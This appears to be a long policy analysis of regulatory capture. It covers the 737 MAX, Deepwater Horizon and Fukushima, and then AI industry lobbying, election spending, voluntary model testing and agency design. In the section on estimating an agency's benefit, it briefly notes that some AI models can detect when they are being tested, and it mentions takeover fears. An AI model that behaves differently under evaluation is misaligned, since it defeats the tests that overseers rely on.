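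The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture", among other failures. Some of its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor several times, including once over lightning protection on the 787. In an internal FAA survey, 43% of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted as FAA representatives said they had felt "undue pressure".

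A panel appointed by the Transportation Department had reached a milder conclusion in January 2020, that the delegation system was effective and should continue. The two findings can be reconciled. An agency that can't hire 10,000 more people has to delegate something, and delegation had worked for many earlier aircraft. But the FAA should not have relied on Boeing employees to volunteer bad news about a product that their managers were hurrying to finish. Much of the failure also came from Boeing concealing information, which can happen to an agency that hasn't been captured.

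Boeing's plan to avoid scrutiny shows the intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require as evidence of capture. But the capture was weak, because the FAA still made Boeing meet thousands of other requirements, and few people would prefer to fly on an airliner that no regulator had examined.

Congress passed reforms in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS to the FAA. The FAA also approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who pressure those employees face penalties. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. The reforms did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts, and the FAA limited how many of the planes Boeing could build. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting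 Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and policed safety on the rigs. On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate, put the economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

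According to Rusch's summary in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and concluded that the companies could have prevented it. The crew misread a pressure test that should have shown that the cement at the bottom of the well was not holding. No federal rule required that test or explained how to interpret it.

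Companies supervised themselves partly because MMS never finished its own rules. From the early 1990s, the agency worked with the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, on plans for companies to identify and manage hazards on their rigs. The institute published these as recommended practices, which companies could ignore. MMS began writing a binding version in 2006 but had not finished it when the well blew out. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, adds that the agency granted hundreds of exemptions from its existing rules and let companies draft regulations that suited them.

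Inspectors were also friendly with the people they inspected. Time's *The Minerals Management Service* quotes the manager of a Louisiana district explaining why his staff had accepted gifts from oil companies: "They've hunted together. They fish together." Time was certain that companies had captured the agency, but said it was too early to tell whether this had caused the accident.

The commission emphasized that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, a co-chair of the commission, said that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety and that regulators were "consistently outmatched" by the industry's expertise, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission also found that the agency's funding stayed flat during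 two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, a research consortium.

Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, gives reasons to doubt that the conflict between revenue and safety explains so much. The government created MMS in 1982 because the previous agency was bad at collecting oil money, and it deliberately put the revenue staff in Colorado, far from the offshore staff on the Gulf. A 2008 scandal, in which employees took gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts, happened in the revenue division, so it is weak evidence about the people who inspected rigs.

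More importantly, politicians and voters had wanted more drilling. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic in 22 congressional hearings with MMS witnesses from 1982 to 1995, but in only one from 1996 to 2009. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans said by almost four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth, but by early 2010 those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

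Obama had some reason to think so. Drilling in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, and this one well released 40 times as much in three months. When disasters are rare and very large, a long record without one is poor evidence that an agency can prevent them. An AI agency might build a similar record.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, only part of the agency's weakness counts as capture. The industry pushed for looser oversight, and its gifts and draft rules were a bad sign, but an agency that does what Congress and the public want is not captured just because an industry wants the same thing. The capture that did occur was probably weak if the alternative was no safety rules, since the companies would hardly have drilled more carefully without inspectors, but it was closer to strong if the alternative was a new agency, which the government chose to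 create.

The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling and, within six months, issued rules on well design, blowout equipment and independent checks. It made the petroleum institute's hazard plans compulsory and later required companies to let any worker stop a dangerous operation. It also split MMS into three agencies, though Carrigan found that this did little to change how the staff worked together. Public attention faded quickly. By March 2011, the lead for economic growth over environmental protection in Gallup's poll had widened to 18 points, and within two years of the spill the administration was again offering most of the promising offshore areas for lease.

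### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a 5.7-meter wave, but the tsunami was around 14 meters high.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was responsible for ensuring that nuclear plants could survive tsunamis, but it belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. Managers asked for more research instead of building defenses. The company gave regulators that figure four days before the 2011 disaster.

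Officials had relied on the companies' word for years. In 1993 a government safety commission asked power companies to help explain why the rules did not need to cover a long loss of electricity, which later destroyed the Fukushima reactors. In 2000 an engineer reported that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and officials passed his name to the company. The falsification became public only in 2002.

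The inquiry by Japan's parliament was the harshest of the four main investigations. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which looked back at the accident after ten years, quotes the inquiry's verdict that TEPCO's management was "manipulative" and "had a large influence on the government regulatory agencies". This finding deserves some caution, because *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of the four inquiries, reports that the people who set up each one expected the others to be biased. But the tsunami estimate and the falsified records don't depend on which inquiry one trusts.

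Japanese regulation also had a flaw that could have existed even if every official had been honest. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident calls it "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and a plant counts as safe if the company passes them. The commission says that American regulators instead set an objective, such as protecting residents if an accident happens, and let the company decide how to meet it. Under the homework style, nobody has to consider a danger that the tasks leave out. Boeing and the FAA similarly maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. Under the White House accord on AI, auditors would also check developers against set tasks, which the developers themselves would have chosen. The companies also appear free to choose their auditors.

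Somebody still has to check whether the company's method works, so an American-style objective would not have been enough by itself. The regulator also does not fully explain the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator and was closer to the earthquake, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, although the government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. Around 160,000 people left their homes, and officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, mostly of old people, to the hardships of evacuation and displacement. The government expects compensation, cleanup and dismantling to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

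Of the three disasters, Fukushima is the best candidate for strong capture. Officials and companies had assured the public for decades that a severe accident could not happen. This made it hard to prepare for one, because new safety measures or realistic evacuation drills would have suggested that the plants were dangerous. It is still hard to believe that Japan would have been safer with no nuclear regulator, but replacing the agency was clearly better than keeping it. In 2012 Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. The authority required every reactor to meet new safety standards before restarting, and in 2024 it rejected one, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault beneath it.

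### Regulators that critics call too cautious

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has a reputation for being strict with companies. It issued no permits to build new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing an application for approval of one design. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission to avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months.

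Regulation is only part of the reason America built so few reactors. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected, and gas was cheap. Companies also abandoned two of the four reactors that the commission approved in 2012 and finished the others years late, largely because of problems with construction. But too much caution can kill people, because without reactors they may burn coal instead, which causes fatal lung and heart disease. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating in response, which led to at least 1,280 deaths from cold in three years, more than radiation from the accident is likely to cause.

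The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) owes much of its reputation to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who repeatedly declined in 1960 and 1961 to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and Peltzman's critics pointed out that innovation had slowed in other countries too. Still, American patients sometimes waited years for good medicines that doctors in Britain were already prescribing.

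Critics have also accused the same agencies of deferring to industry. In 2001 the nuclear commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection. Workers later found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the commission's decision. The FDA began charging companies fees in 1992 to pay for faster reviews, and critics have worried ever since that the agency depends on the industry's money. In 1999 it approved the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

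An agency can therefore be slow with most applications and lenient with a few, so neither "captured" nor "too cautious" fully describes it. The drug agency is also one of the better arguments against assuming that capture is inevitable. Moss and Carpenter cite it as a case where regulation produces enough useful information to overcome the regulator's dependence on companies for expertise. Companies must run controlled trials they might not otherwise have paid for, and doctors learn which drugs work. An AI agency could produce similarly useful information if it made developers run tests whose results outsiders could check.

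### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation has the most impressive record of any dangerous industry with a strong regulator. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that between 1968 and 1977 one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, the figure was one in 13.7 million. That is about 39 times safer. With four billion boardings a year, the difference in deaths is

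(4 billion ÷ 350,000) − (4 billion ÷ 13.7 million) ≈ 11,400 − 300 = 11,100 a year

Regulators deserve only part of the credit for safer flying. Engines became more reliable, radar and simulators improved, and airlines wanted to avoid crashes because they frighten customers and destroy expensive planes. But regulators required much of the equipment and training, and they spread the lessons of each accident to every airline. Throughout this period, the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for some of its checks. A regulator can therefore delegate checks and still have a very good safety record, at least when the people doing the checking can speak freely.

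Regulators can also fail badly without being captured. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA had data on more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near the airport in about three years. The agency had not acted on the data, although no manufacturer had persuaded it not to.

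Aviation became safe largely by learning from many crashes. Each killed at most a few hundred people, and investigators could usually recover the wreckage, find the cause and ground similar planes. AI regulators could learn in the same way from incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but not from the disaster that Scher and colleagues fear, in which a superintelligent system disempowers humanity. An agency would have to prevent that disaster on the first try, which none of the agencies discussed here has had to do.

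### A break-even test

Nobody can know in advance whether companies will capture a new AI agency. A simple calculation shows how likely capture would have to be before the agency did more harm than good. It is only an illustration, and it uses four numbers:

- *a* is the share of the expected harm that an honest agency removes.
- *b* is the share that a captured agency removes. It is negative if false assurance makes people less careful and increases the harm.
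- *c* is the probability of capture.
- *k* is the cost of the agency, as a share of the expected harm.

The agency helps, on average, when

(1 − c)a + cb > k

If an honest agency is worth its cost and a captured one is not, we can rearrange this to find the limit on the probability of capture:

c < (a − k) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose an honest agency would halve the harm (*a* = 0.5) and a captured one would increase it by a tenth (*b* = −0.1). If the agency costs nothing, the limit is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. If a captured agency would instead increase the harm by half, the limit falls to 50%.

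Real agencies do have costs. In the earlier example of a licensing system, AI customers paid $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the expected harm was 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. The cost was therefore a quarter of the harm, which lowers the limits a good deal:

| Effect of a captured agency (*b*) | Limit on *c* with no cost | Limit on *c* when *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 30% of the harm (0.3) | No limit | No limit |
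| Makes no difference (0) | 100% | 50% |
| Increases the harm by 10% (−0.1) | 83% | 42% |
| Increases the harm by 50% (−0.5) | 50% | 25% |
| Doubles the harm (−1) | 33% | 17% |

Capture is weak in the top row, meaning that the agency still removes more harm than it costs even if companies are certain to capture it. Capture is strong in all the other rows with a cost of 0.25. An over-cautious agency has a high *k*, and if *k* is greater than *a*, it does more harm than good even when it is completely honest.

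The three disasters are most useful for estimating *b*. They suggest that a captured safety regulator usually still prevents some harm, but that false assurance is a danger. Airlines and foreign regulators trusted the FAA's approval of the MAX, and pilots flew it without knowing that MCAS existed. In Japan, official promises of safety discouraged preparations that would have saved lives. Similarly, a power company might skip its own tests of an AI model and connect it to its control systems because the government had approved the model. Whether *b* is negative depends on how careful people would have been without the agency, which no inquiry can observe directly.

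We can't use these disasters to estimate *c*, the probability of capture, because investigators studied these agencies only because something had gone terribly wrong. An agency that prevents an accident doesn't get an 18-month congressional investigation. Moss and Carpenter draw on a wider range of agencies and suspect that strong capture is rare, but they do not claim to have counted how often it happens.

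These cases also can't be used to estimate *a*, the share of expected harm that an honest agency would remove, for AI. Engineers understand why wings stall and how reactors overheat, so an honest inspector can rely on well-established checks. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are newer, and some models can detect that they are being tested. If an honest AI agency could remove only a tenth of the expected harm, and a captured one would increase it by a tenth, the agency would be worth creating only if the chance of capture were below 50%, even if it cost nothing. If it cost more than a tenth of the expected harm, it would not be worth creating, however independent its officials were.

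## How much influence AI companies have over their overseers now

To judge how likely AI companies are to capture a future agency, we can look at how much influence they have now over the legislators and officials who deal with them. This is more direct than studying past disasters, from which we can't estimate that likelihood. The companies spend millions on lobbying and elections, hire former officials, and mostly decide which unreleased models the American and British governments may test. But governments are investigating two of the companies, and several states have passed laws that much of the industry opposed.

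### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

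The first step guards against circular arguments. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every policy makes somebody richer. A researcher who looks for winners will therefore always find some, and can then call them the captors. Carpenter and Moss (2014) write in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that the third step rules out coincidence and cases where officials had good reasons to give weight to the industry's circumstances.

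Few accusations pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest, but they have doubts about the proof even in that case. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture. Proof of intent also tends to come out late. Boeing's minutes about MCAS became public only after two crashes and a congressional investigation, so the lack of similar documents about AI companies is only weak evidence that they haven't captured their overseers.

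For the first step, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can look for the public interest in the laws that elected politicians have passed. This works fairly well in Europe, which has an AI Act. It is harder in Washington, because Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI that an agency could depart from.

### Lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's analysis of their disclosures, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

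Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives separate second-quarter lobbying figures for several companies. The figure for Anthropic is the joint total of $3.17 million from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), minus OpenAI's spending.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
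| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | About $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety and privacy, and OpenAI's on copyright.

Lobbying money pays for a lot of contact with officials. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, about one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, mostly for corporate clients, according to a Public Citizen report described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). The companies could easily afford more. At $2 million a quarter, Anthropic would spend $8 million a year, about 0.012% of its annualized revenue of $65 billion.

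Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That overstates the case, since AI companies disagree about regulation and Anthropic lobbies for some rules. Other industries also lobby against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did, and a group representing songwriters and music publishers paid more than Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government.

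Lobbying totals are evidence that AI companies want to influence policy and can get meetings with policymakers, but not of what the companies asked for or whether they got it. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. Lobbyists may have helped to keep Congress from regulating frontier developers, but Congress is also deadlocked on many subjects that AI companies don't care about, so it might have failed to act without any lobbying.

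### Election spending on both sides

AI executives and investors also fund super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

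The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections.

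The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally there.

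After that race the networks became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from campaign finance records in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

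The networks may still claim high success rates. White (2026) writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, on which the AI groups modeled themselves, advertised a win rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Those winners may still be grateful, which could matter more to a company than deciding who wins.

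Both networks say they intend their election spending to change policy. The spending is poor evidence of capture, though, because the donors wanted opposite things and much of it didn't achieve its goal. The fear it creates is harder to measure, since a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in election results.

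### Staff who move between companies and governments

Several people who built the government testing bodies came from frontier developers. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI.

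Others have moved from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, led it when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and joined Anthropic the following year. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the British government for them. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026).

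The best-known European case is that of Aura Salla, who used to lead Meta's lobbying in Brussels. In 2024 she won a seat in the European Parliament, which is separate from the AI Office.

Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, describes such hiring as a tool for getting lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Former officials do have useful contacts in government. But showing capture requires identifying a decision that an official made differently because of a past or future employer, and there is no public evidence of one in any of these cases. Kelly's move to Anthropic looks bad because she had signed an agreement with the company, but OpenAI signed one too, and her job at Anthropic concerns socially useful applications of AI rather than lobbying. Christiano had warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years, so he is unlikely to have been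 lenient with the companies.

One appointment suggests that a background at Anthropic can be a disadvantage. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run its testing center. While Burns was completing the paperwork, the department picked Chris Fall instead, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), and the director of the center's parent agency has filled in since.

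Broader data on the revolving door is scarce. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. That is mildly reassuring, but these officers mainly managed how their own departments used AI, so they had much less to offer a frontier developer than someone who had tested its models or written rules for it.

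### Testing by permission

The American center tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave the center access to each company's major new models before and after release. The center later renegotiated both agreements and signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

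Companies can withdraw from testing, so an official who publishes a harsh report on one model may not get to see the next one. This gives testers a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies. The center's formal role could add to this pressure. When the Commerce Department renamed the center in 2025, it said the center would "serve as industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

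Britain has the same difficulty. Google confirmed to Time in August 2025 that it had shared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with the British institute only after releasing it. The European Union's AI Office is the exception, because it has been able to demand access since August 2026.

Money is another constraint. ABC News reports that the American center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in a single quarter.

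The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. This is plausibly a case of policy moving away from the public interest, since outsiders can't learn from unpublished tests. Critics fear that officials will change or tone down the center's findings out of deference to the industry, but nobody has shown that a company asked the center to stop publishing. The center also reports informally to the White House, which could be another source of pressure. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company might want a well-funded federal tester because it takes the risks seriously or because it hopes that friendly federal tests will replace strict state laws.

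The government can sometimes pressure companies even when it has no legal power to compel them. Axios mentions that OpenAI faced government delays in releasing a model in the summer. A company can therefore find it hard to refuse an agreement that is legally voluntary.

### How the European code changed

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, tells them how to comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from late 2024 to July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

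Two changes in the third draft, published in March 2025, suited the developers:

- Large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of optional ones.
- Developers no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy, although the draft encouraged them to do so.

The experts kept other terms that companies disliked. Google and industry groups complained that the copyright rules and the requirement for outside testing went beyond the AI Act. The final code still requires independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for models similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

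Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in April 2025 that model developers had attended separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to take part. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested that the code's third draft narrowed what legislators had agreed.

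This is one of the stronger cases, because the act describes the public interest, and the companies had both a motive and privileged access. The evidence is weaker that they caused discrimination to be moved to the optional list. The act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too, so the experts could have moved it for legal reasons. Developers also need to talk to the people writing technical rules for them. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying that it went beyond the act, which suggests that at least one large company didn't get what it wanted.

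### Who gave regulators evidence

The November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues measures influence through public comments more systematically. It covers 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. All 40 had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The agencies had received 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded 10,452 of them for being shorter than two pages, and further exclusions left 2,664.

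Researchers used an AI model to find every source cited in each comment, and checked its results against 101 comments they had marked by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

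Trade associations usually represent the same businesses, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may describe their experience and leave the legal case to the associations. Counting only the companies' comments therefore understates how much evidence the industry supplied.

The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Only 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

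The study is good evidence that companies' research doesn't dominate the written record. It can't show who persuaded the officials, because many of the proposals have not yet become rules.

### Investigations and laws that companies opposed

Events of the past few months suggest that AI companies do not control their overseers. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the company said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

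An agency that served OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have issued these subpoenas. They suggest that the two companies don't control the FTC, but they are weaker evidence that the FTC is independent. Its chair sits on President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and VandeHei and Allen write that the administration and its allies deeply distrust effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which Anthropic has roots. An investigation could be a sincere response to the summer's break-ins, a way to punish a company the White House dislikes, or both. An agency that takes orders from politicians isn't captured by industry, but it may not serve the public any better.

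The European Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. The Commission has not yet penalized either company, and a regulator can open an investigation and then settle it on lenient terms.

Companies have suffered clearer defeats in legislatures. Meta, investors and many technology lobbyists wanted a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Two months later, California passed SB 53 over objections from Meta and several trade associations, though Anthropic endorsed it. Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring independent audits.

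New York's RAISE Act shows how companies can get a bill weakened after the legislature passes it. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who could veto the bill. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

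The industry had asked for weaker rules, and policy moved measurably toward its position if we take the version the legislature passed as a measure of the public interest. But Hochul said she wanted to match California's law, and a common standard has advantages for the public as well as for companies. She might have asked for some of the same changes if nobody had lobbied her.

### Access, influence or capture

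The table applies the second and third parts of Carpenter and Moss's test to this evidence.

| Evidence | Did policy move toward the companies? | Did companies seek this? | Did they cause it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying totals | Not shown | They wanted different things | Not shown | Access |
| Election spending | Not shown | Donors wanted opposite things | Not shown | Attempted influence |
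| Staff moves | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Access |
| Voluntary testing | No compulsory testing existed before | Some favored it, others asked for mandatory tests | Not shown | Dependence on companies |
| End of the US center's published reports | In their favor, probably | No evidence | Not shown | Possible political interference |
| European code | On some points | Yes | Plausible, but disputed | Probable influence |
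| Changes to the RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Probably in part | Influence |

None of this proves capture by their standard. The RAISE Act and the European code come closest, but in both cases people dispute whether the weaker version was worse for the public. Someone who thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe will see the loss of New York's ban on dangerous releases as a serious harm, while someone who thinks the ban was too vague to enforce will see a reasonable correction. Even if the loss was a serious harm, it would be weak capture at most, since New York will still have more regulation than before.

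The standard also works less well for laws that never pass, because there is no regulation to compare with the public interest. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53 and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but so had prominent academics and several Democratic members of Congress. If companies have decisive influence in Washington, they may use it mainly to persuade politicians not to create a regulator, which is the hardest kind of influence to prove.

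## How an agency could be built to resist capture

If Congress creates an AI agency, it can write protections against capture into the law that establishes it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, gives a theory of how such protections should work. It treats capture as something a company pays for, at a price that a legislature can raise or lower.

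### The price of an honest report

The theory involves a legislature, an official and a company with a secret. In the original paper the company is a monopoly hiding the fact that its costs are low. For an AI agency, the secret might be a test result showing that a new AI model can help someone build a biological weapon. Events run in this order:

1. The legislature can't examine the company itself, so it sends an official and promises a reward for evidence.
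2. The official finds either proof or nothing. Officials can hide proof, but they can't invent it.
3. If there is proof, the company offers the official something to keep quiet.
4. The official reports the proof or claims to have found nothing.
5. The legislature acts on the report. It can't tell an official who found nothing from one who is hiding something.

Suppose that hiding the result is worth D to the company, which will therefore spend up to D on silence. Much of that money is wasted, because bribery is illegal and the company has to rely on clumsier favors such as a future job. If each dollar the company spends is worth k to the official, its best offer is worth kD. The official will be honest if

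reward for reporting ≥ kD

With D = $1 billion and k = 0.01, the reward has to be at least $10 million, about 50 years' salary for a senior civil servant. If one test in 20 found a problem, rewards would average $500,000 a test. That is much less than a disaster would cost, but Congress is unlikely to pay officials millions for doing their jobs.

The US government does pay such sums to outsiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and one received $279 million in 2023, but the law excludes the staff of financial regulators from these awards. A bonus for bad news might also tempt AI testers to exaggerate, since their results leave more room for interpretation than Laffont and Tirole's theory allows.

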